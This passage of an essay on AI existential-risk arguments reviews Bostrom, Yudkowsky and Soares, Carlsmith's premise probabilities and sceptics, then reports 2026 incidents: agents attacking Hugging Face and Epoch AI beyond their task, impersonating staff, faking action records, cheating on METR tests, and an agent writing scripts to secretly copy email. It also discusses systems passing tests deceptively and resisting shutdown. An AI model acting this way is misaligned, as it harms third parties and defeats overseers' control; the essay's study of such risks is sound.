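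The tendency to seek power has exceptions. A machine might change its own goal so that potential bargaining partners can trust it. A machine that faces equally powerful rivals, or that lacks the technology to expand easily, may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. The tendency is strongest in what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent that has no serious rivals and can set policy for the whole world.

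*Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a series on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls the claim that the first superintelligence could become a singleton the "first mover thesis". Its plausibility depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the capability of AI systems doubles every two years, the leader's system is about 19% more capable, and its rivals can probably contain it. If capability doubles every month because the system is improving itself, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Nobody can measure capability this precisely, but the example shows why people who expect gradual progress worry less about a single machine taking over.

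The treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that testing would reveal the danger in time. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom imagines years in which driverless trucks crash less often as their software improves. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sealed environment, sees only good behaviour, and releases it. But a system with a harmful goal would also behave well under test if it were intelligent enough to realise that misbehaving would get it shut down.

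Suppose half of the systems a laboratory might produce have harmful goals, and all the others are good and behave well during testing. If only one in ten of the harmful systems also behaves well, a system that passes has a 91% chance of being good. If every harmful system behaves well, that chance is 50%, the same as before the test.

The turn need not be planned. Bostrom describes a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does so by giving helpful answers and earning money, because it hasn't thought of a more effective way. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

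Most of these premises would be just as true of a superintelligence that cared about people. It would have the same reasons to keep running, protect its goal and gather resources, and it might gain a decisive lead, but it would use that lead to cure diseases. The conclusion depends most on the claim that a harmful goal is easier to build than a good one. A weaker form of the argument can hold without some of the other premises. Carlsmith, for example, does not assume that a single system comes to dominate, because many systems could together take control from people. If harmful systems misbehaved early, people would get warnings, although competition might lead some to keep building the systems anyway.

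Orthogonality concerns which machines are possible, so it doesn't establish this crucial claim. Bostrom notes that we can't infer from it how easy any particular goal would be to install. He thinks it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, since a short formula defines pi and nobody has a formula for welfare. It is less obvious if machines can learn what people want from examples.

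Bostrom didn't think the problem was insoluble. He points out in the book that people have the advantage of making the first move. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asks what people would live for in a world where AI had gone well and machines could do everything for them. In his 2026 paper, he defends accepting a considerable risk to reach such a world.

### The paperclip maker

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a manufacturer builds one to run its factory. At first the machine cuts waste and negotiates lower steel prices, which pleases the owner. It then works out that it could make more paperclips with more computers, factories and metal. It also predicts that the owner will switch it off once he has enough paperclips, so it copies itself to other machines before he tries. Eventually it kills people, without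 anger, because they might interfere, they occupy land that could hold factories, and their bodies contain atoms it could use.

Asking for fewer paperclips would not necessarily help. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32. Once it has made them, it might be 99.9% sure that it has counted correctly. Another check could raise that to 99.99%, and if checking has no downside for the machine, it has a reason to check again and to acquire more resources for checking. The designers could prevent this if they thought in advance to penalize the machine for using resources, or to have it stop once it is sure enough.

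The example shows that a sufficiently powerful machine could kill people while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, without any malice, so Andreessen's point that AI isn't alive doesn't answer it. But the example assumes, without providing evidence, that someone builds a machine with one overriding goal, that the machine pursues this goal with complete consistency, and that it can overpower everyone.

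### What Yudkowsky and Soares add

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the companies building today's AI don't choose its goals, unlike the manufacturer in the paperclip example. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, they claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques".

They describe current AI systems as "grown, not crafted". To make a language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers over and over so that the model's output scores better. The engineers choose the structure, the training material and the scoring, but nobody writes in the model's goals or can yet reliably determine them from the finished numbers. Training rewards good behaviour, but several different goals could produce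 the same behaviour during training.

Pessimists often compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and who later invented contraception. Carlsmith finds the comparison somewhat sobering, though he stresses that people can steer training in ways that nobody steered evolution.

This supports the premise Bostrom's argument most depends on. If developers cannot aim a system at a goal, it doesn't matter whether they have chosen a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares also use quite a low standard for success. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on their book's website, describes aligning a superintelligence as getting useful work from it reliably and without a catastrophe. They think even that would be very difficult.

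They also argue that humanity gets only one attempt. Developers can learn from a chatbot's failure, but the first failure of a system strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. A comment in the online discussion *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls these two situations "Before" and "After". Gradual progress doesn't remove the difference, because even if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, one will be the first that could kill everyone. Methods tested only on weaker systems will have to work on that one.

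Even with only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, developers could practise on weaker systems first. Engineers can rarely repair a space probe after launch, but they test its parts on the ground, and many probes work. This is reassuring only to the extent that tests of weaker systems predict how stronger ones will behave. Unlike a probe, a superintelligence might behave differently because it knows it is being tested.

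These two additions explain only part of the authors' near-certainty. Someone could accept both and still think humanity had a fair chance of getting lucky. According to *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the book presents its story of how disaster might happen only as an example. Optimists have stories too, so a reader might decide that the truth is somewhere in between.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject that conclusion in *Are you just pessimistic?*, another page on the book's website. They imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years exactly eight whales will exist, all of them purple. A writer could fill a book with stories in which this comes true, but nobody should give it a 50% chance, because it is one narrow outcome among a vast number. They think a future in which a superintelligence happens to leave people alive and well is similarly narrow, because people are almost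 never the most efficient solution to a problem, and a machine with nearly any other goal would therefore have no use for them.

The whale prediction is absurd because nobody is trying to bring it about. If a powerful government were breeding purple whales and had decided to keep eight, the prediction would be much more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such an outcome won't happen unless the dominant forces in the world are steering towards it. AI developers are trying to steer towards a good outcome, so Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of catastrophe depends on the claim that developers' methods give them hardly any influence over a superintelligence's goals. Bostrom leaves open how much influence developers could have, which is the main reason he calls catastrophe a plausible default where Yudkowsky and Soares call it the expected result.

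Their claim is also narrower than the book's title suggests. They think humanity could become able to build superintelligence safely, given a lot more time. They are enthusiastic about nuclear power, biotechnology and most other technologies, and they don't think of themselves as pessimists by temperament. They add that even someone who put the danger at fifty-fifty would have more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. The response they propose is a worldwide halt.

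### Goertzel and LeCun on machine goals

Goertzel has argued with Yudkowsky about this since 2000 and once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he grants that nobody can rule out extinction, and that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. But he argues that people won't pick one at random. They will build "mind children", which start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

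This is a good reply to the point about purple whales because it changes the question from how many possible goals are harmful to how likely a particular method of building AI is to produce a harmful one. We cannot answer that question by counting possible goals.

Goertzel also denies that intelligence and values are independent in practice. He accepts that a brilliant mind with stupid values could exist in theory, but thinks certain kinds of mind naturally develop certain kinds of values. He argues that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend compassion more widely than other mammals do. He also cites language models as evidence, because training can influence how they behave.

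Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a version of orthogonality on which superintelligent machines with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in theory, and Goertzel could accept this. Carlsmith notes that Bostrom's thesis is compatible with strong correlations between intelligence and goals in the machines people actually build. So Goertzel hasn't refuted orthogonality, but if he is right about such a correlation, the thesis gives us little reason to expect harmful goals.

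His evidence for the correlation is mixed. Unlike reptiles, mammals feed their young with milk, and many live in groups, so either trait could explain their warmth instead of intelligence. A machine would have neither trait unless its designers found a way to imitate it. The evidence from language models partly works against him, because if training can give a model kind values, different training could give an equally intelligent model cruel ones, as we would expect if orthogonality is true. The same evidence is more awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who think developers have very little control over what a system pursues. They can answer that training has so far shaped behaviour, which a treacherous system could imitate, but that nobody has shown that it shapes goals.

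Goertzel accuses the book of treating beneficial general AI as impossible, but the book's claim covers only methods like the current ones. He is building Hyperon, a system with a different design, partly because he thinks language models lack the structure for human-level intelligence and partly because he wants a system capable of moral reflection. He may be closer to the book than he sounds on whether the current approach would produce a trustworthy superintelligence.

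LeCun objects to a different premise, that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that people confuse the two. Our ancestors were often violent primates for whom social dominance brought reproductive success, so evolution linked intelligence with the drive to dominate in humans. Like Andreessen, they add that AI never evolved a survival instinct. LeCun later told TIME that orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, have no wish to dominate anyone.

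LeCun and Zador conclude that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, so LeCun and Goertzel can't both be right about how goals and intelligence relate. LeCun's disagreement with Bostrom is instead about instrumental convergence, and the point about evolution doesn't answer Bostrom's argument. Bostrom argues that a machine without a survival instinct would still have reasons to survive, just as people have reasons to file tax returns without any instinct for it.

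In a debate quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and a person in the room has a 1% chance of switching it off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it can disable the person without losing points, its expected score is 1, so the best plan for fetching coffee includes disabling the person, even though the robot has no hatred or desire for power.

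Russell is right about the mathematics, but the robot in the example has no goal except coffee. If it lost 0.02 points for disabling a person, leaving the person alone would be the better plan. LeCun proposes restrictions of this kind. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he wants systems with explicit objectives and built-in guardrails, which he compares to the careful engineering that makes aeroplanes safe. But designers might not foresee everything that a much more intelligent machine could do, and a trained system might not adopt the restrictions they wrote. When LeCun says that "we set their goals", he assumes what Yudkowsky and Soares deny, though he may mean the systems he hopes to build, since he thinks current language models are the wrong design.

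In the TIME interview, the journalist Billy Perrigo pressed LeCun on the possibility that a person with an urge to dominate could give that goal to an AI. According to Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, LeCun answered that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do with people. That could work if the good systems were at least as strong as the bad ones and their owners could trust them. It would fail if a bad system gained a decisive lead, or if the supposedly good systems had the same hidden fault.

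In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he expects scientists to go on directing them, as a professor directs students who may be cleverer than she is. Professors can do that because students need their approval and usually share their aims. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether a superintelligence would need scientists' approval or share their aims.

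### Multiplying the premises

Others accept that each premise of the pessimists' argument could be true but doubt that they all are. Each uncertain premise lowers the probability of the conclusion. To estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, for example, Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities.

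| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build powerful AI systems that plan and that understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power after release and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
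| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

No premise in the table has a probability below 40%, yet the result is only about 5%. It is also very sensitive to the inputs. Giving every premise 90% produces 53%, and giving every premise 50% produces less than 2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values he considered reasonable, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He warns readers to put very little weight on the figures, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

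One reply is that people who multiply in this way tend to treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Suppose three premises all depend on whether alignment is hard, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is hard, each premise has a 90% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is about 36%, because if alignment is hard, all three premises are usually true. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, since each of his figures assumes that the earlier premises are true, but the adjustment is hard to make. A person who has just imagined AI systems causing a trillion dollars of damage should revise many of her other beliefs before she estimates the next step, and she may not revise them enough.

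The number of premises can also distort the result. People hesitate to call anything 99% likely, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits the check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer premises can also hide how many separate things have to happen.

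Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because such a system could cause a catastrophe without all his premises being true. He would add a percentage point or two for that. His estimate also excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers dangers of this kind more fundamental than a machine escaping control, because even an obedient superintelligence would make it easier for people to create dangerous technologies. If those dangers also carried a 5% risk, and the two risks were independent, the total would be nearly 10%.

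Carlsmith's 5% also isn't directly comparable to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, because it accounts for the chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070, or will have much reason to, whereas their claim begins with "if anyone builds it". Taking the first two premises in the table as true raises the figure to about 10%. Someone who shared their view of current methods might also raise the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems to nearly 100%, which would bring the result to about 25%.

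Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about what happens after things start to go wrong. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, even if they are not superintelligent. He expects a good number of early warnings, and he thinks people might still recover after a trillion dollars of damage. Yudkowsky and Soares think the failure that matters would come from a system so powerful that no one could recover. To be 95% sure of catastrophe, they would have to assign the last four premises an average probability of almost 99%.

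## The sceptics who reject both forecasts

Kurzweil and Bostrom both expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to change the world, for better or for worse, soon after someone builds it. Sceptics think both men are wrong about this, but disagree with one another about why.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential sceptical case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from a discovery to its effects into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. People then learn to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws adapt to them. Something different limits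 how fast each stage can go, and a better model removes only the first of these limits. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it. People therefore have many chances to intervene, even if capabilities keep rising quickly. They think this would hold even for a system that improved its own design, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to respond to harms that nobody predicted.

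Narayanan and Kapoor cite evidence that people are slow to adopt AI. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to only 12% in 2024. But they also report that the use of thinking models jumped once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Part of the delay came from a menu that few people bothered to open. One change to the product removed that obstacle, but hospitals and courts are unlikely to change so easily.

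*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. A more serious difficulty is that the pessimists' scenario doesn't need wide adoption. If a dangerous system escapes from the laboratory that built it, it makes no difference how few other people use AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into another company's computers while OpenAI was still testing them.

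Narayanan and Kapoor could count such a test as deployment. In that case, the earliest adopters are the AI companies, and they adopt very fast. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September, according to the company's November update, *Research acceleration*. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect time to adapt to changes in employment, but a much weaker reason to expect time to recover from an accident at a leading laboratory.

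The two sceptics also claim that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The July break-in counts against that claim. Containing such agents may be easy and OpenAI may have done it badly, but then safety depends on companies containing them properly every time.

### Whether current methods have a ceiling

LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that today's methods lead to general intelligence. LeCun's doubts concern language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. One of his arguments is that small errors accumulate. A system with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step has about a 90% chance of getting through ten steps, but only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred. Marcus argues that today's systems do well on problems resembling their training data and fail unpredictably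 on unfamiliar ones.

LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but he assumes that the error rate per step stays the same and that the system can't repair its mistakes. If the rate falls to 0.5%, the chance of getting through a hundred steps without an error rises to 61%. A system that checks its own work can succeed more often than that.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a fairly direct test of Marcus's objection. An AI system plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Early results seemed to vindicate the sceptics. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. A later Anthropic model reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

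ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September with the organisation's standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. The standard one is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, but only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores.

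Even that comparison is imperfect, because ARC Prize had meanwhile reworded its standard prompt to encourage models to carry notes forward. Such changes can matter a lot. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model's scores tripled without any change to the model. But the rise from 1.5% to 62.7% is more than fortyfold, so the new prompt is unlikely to explain most of it.

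ARC Prize had also expected that AI systems, even once they could solve the games, would need far more trial and error than people. But with the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence against a low ceiling on what current systems can do with unfamiliar problems, though it doesn't prove general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the first general AI. ARC Prize makes no such claim, because its games are small and closed, their rules never vary by chance, and each has a definite goal.

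LeCun could reply that companies no longer train their best systems only to predict text. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. So he could be right that predicting text is not enough, even though anyone who inferred that AI companies would soon stop making progress was wrong.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more broadly that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can rise without limit. He argues that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that a later model will at some point surpass people. This reply doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments. The need for experiments, like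 the time cells need to grow in Amodei's example, limits how fast a superintelligence could learn, but not how capable it could eventually become.

### How much work AI can finish alone

A system can be very good at puzzles and still be unable to do a job. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system works, and a system with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results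 on the rest.

METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tasks were no longer hard enough for the models. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found it cheating, by exploiting flaws in the tests, more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the runs that involved cheating.

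In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The measurements now include much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Kapoor said this didn't surprise him.

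Companies' records of their own work show the same gap. OpenAI estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, although METR's chart had already passed 16 hours by then. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, and that forecasters who extend METR's curve therefore expect far too much. He also says the gap is widening.

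He is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could manage at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. The agents remain unreliable, and success varies with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. A manager who needs work to be right nearly every time still has to check it.

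Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. METR spent nearly three months inside Anthropic looking for signs of this. It concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it had little confidence in that number. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the result. AI was mainly assisting researchers rather than replacing them. This falls short of an intelligence explosion, but it is the kind of evidence Narayanan and Kapoor said should count against them.

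### One ideology behind two forecasts

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that optimists and pessimists belong to one family of movements, which they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to enhance people through technology, spread intelligence through space, or do as much good as possible for the very distant future. Gebru and Torres see Kurzweil's paradise and Bostrom's catastrophe as two versions of the same story, in which general AI decides humanity's fate. They argue that this story flatters the companies building AI and draws attention away from people those companies already harm, such as badly paid data workers and those whom biased systems treat unfairly. They would rather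 have engineers build testable systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes a similar case and adds a good point about definitions. In a 2002 essay, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if it lived fairly and sustainably for a million years without major new technology. Many people would reject that judgment, but they can reject it and still think extinction would be terrible.

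Where a belief comes from affects how much weight other people's agreement deserves, though it doesn't settle whether the belief is true. If many signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* learned to worry from the same few books and institutions, their 350 signatures are much weaker evidence than 350 independent judgments. But the worry has since spread well beyond those circles. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which calls for fear and aggressive regulation, appeared in The Nation, a left-wing magazine with little sympathy for Silicon Valley.

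Attention to one danger can crowd out another, though it needn't. A reviewer on Jotwell, where legal scholars review new work, points out that even Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses. Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. For example, an outside auditor with access to a company's systems could look for bias and for signs of deception.

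### Kaplan's reading of the 2026 incidents

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, has suggested that something like general AI may already exist. But in October 2026 he told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the idea of machines rising up to wipe out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense".

Kaplan explains the July break-in at more length in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its model's safety controls, which Kaplan compares to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. The thousand or so agents were copies of one program running in parallel, each working on a different problem. He denies that they "broke out". He says the test environment had failed, and he blames incompetence and negligence. He thinks AI systems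 are products, and that a company which releases a dangerous one is like a toymaker who didn't realise that a child could choke on the toy.

Kaplan is right that talk of rogue machines can hide a company's responsibility, but his explanation makes the incident only slightly less worrying. Amodei's worry about systems that all fail together applies to a thousand copies of one program. Unlike a car without brakes, which rolls into a wall, these agents coordinated even though they were meant to work separately. The pessimists' argument also holds if the engineers were at fault, because they fear that a careless company will one day make the same mistake with a much stronger system.

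Kaplan doesn't say that extinction is impossible, but he considers it about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison is weak because companies are trying to build AGI, while none is trying to bring aliens here. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND offers a more careful version of the same doubt in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they rely on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering as possible routes, and found that anyone trying to cause extinction would face major obstacles, though they wrote that the threat "cannot be ruled out".

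### What the sceptics' doubts imply for precaution

If general AI arrives late, or turns out weaker than both camps expect, a catastrophe in the next few years is less likely. How much this should lower our estimate of the risk depends on how sure we are that the sceptics are right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis might be wrong, and say that if it is, it will probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

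Suppose someone is 80% confident that the sceptics are right, and puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1% if they are right and 10% if they are wrong. Her overall estimate is about 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. To lower it to 0.2%, she would have to be about 99% confident in them. That would be hard to justify after a year in which the best score on a test of unfamiliar problems rose from almost nothing to 62.7%.

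A late arrival would also weaken the case for halting development now more than the case for research that may take decades, because a halt has immediate drawbacks. But if LeCun is right that general AI needs a different design, some of what developers learn from controlling language models may not apply to it, and the extra years would provide less useful practice than they seem to.

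## Evidence on whether advanced AI keeps human aims and accepts correction

Even if the sceptics are wrong and AI keeps growing more powerful, optimists and pessimists would still disagree about several facts that researchers can begin to check. Optimists such as Kurzweil expect AI to take on human values because people build and use it. They also expect people to repair its faults as they appear, and power to stay spread over many systems. Pessimists expect training to produce good behaviour without good aims. They fear that nobody will be able to repair the fault that matters most, and that one system, or several acting together, could end up with most of the power.

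All the evidence so far comes from systems that are below superintelligence and that people could still shut down. It can show how today's systems behave when nobody is watching closely and how quickly companies notice, but not how a system would behave if it could win a conflict with its makers.

### Good conduct in ordinary use, and under pressure

Optimists and pessimists both expect today's AI systems to behave well most of the time, so ordinary good behavior is weak evidence for either view, though frequent bad behavior would have counted against the optimists.

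According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checks their actions before they take effect. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions. The rate is only a rough guide to the agents' aims, because some of the blocked actions were probably harmless mistakes and the monitor may have missed dangerous ones.

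The two camps' predictions differ more when an agent has no permitted way to do what people asked. In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task: obtain the official answers to non-existent problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The company repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, but did not tell them to hack anything or impersonate anyone.

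About 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and private records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report on the experiment, says Epoch then opened a message line to its staff to study the agents. In three hours Epoch counted 487 messages, 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared, and more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation records. Some agents posed as Epoch employees. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real one.

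These counts don't separate the model's own tendencies from the effect of an order never to give up. Epoch also couldn't confirm Trajectory Labs' statement that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone, and they still attacked an organisation whose only connection to their instructions was that it owned the benchmark.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to use one specified weakness in one piece of software, but about 700 of them instead attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models write out before they act. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning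 and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but rarely held back. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents did refuse. Another agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to some data. It dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get round security, even though the agents were probably already helping to break into a company. The optimists are right that models learn a great deal about human values, but in July the agents rarely acted on that knowledge.

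The investigators also looked for deception. At least 20% of the agents in their sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% faked some part of it. Every fake the investigators found was a small test meant to fool an automated marker. They found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. These percentages apply only to agents that had already found one another and begun to cheat together. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched on the benchmark never joined in.

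After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, 20 of 20,000 agents would still compromise infrastructure, and in July a message from a single agent started the exchange that drew in the others.

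This comparison fits neither camp's view well. Changing the setting greatly altered the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would not lead us to expect that, though they could again reply that only the behaviour changed. Kurzweil expects human values to be part of the machine, yet the good behaviour depended heavily on the setting.

Training had also encouraged some of the behaviour. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of its systems and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced the probing. The company believes the messages began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams. In November it disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*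 reports OpenAI's tentative explanation that this behaviour came from a safety measure, training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

These cases support the pessimists' claim that developers do not choose a system's aims directly, but they do not show that the resulting aims are usually dangerous. Researchers would have better evidence if they could predict such behaviour from a model's training, remove the cause, and find that the improvement held in situations the training had not covered. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to commission inquiries into the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them. METR's own inquiry into the July breach did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

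### How the breach of Hugging Face unfolded

The July breach is also evidence about whether people can correct AI's failures after they happen. It is the best-documented case so far of people having to correct one quickly.

ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. It estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents later discussed with one another.

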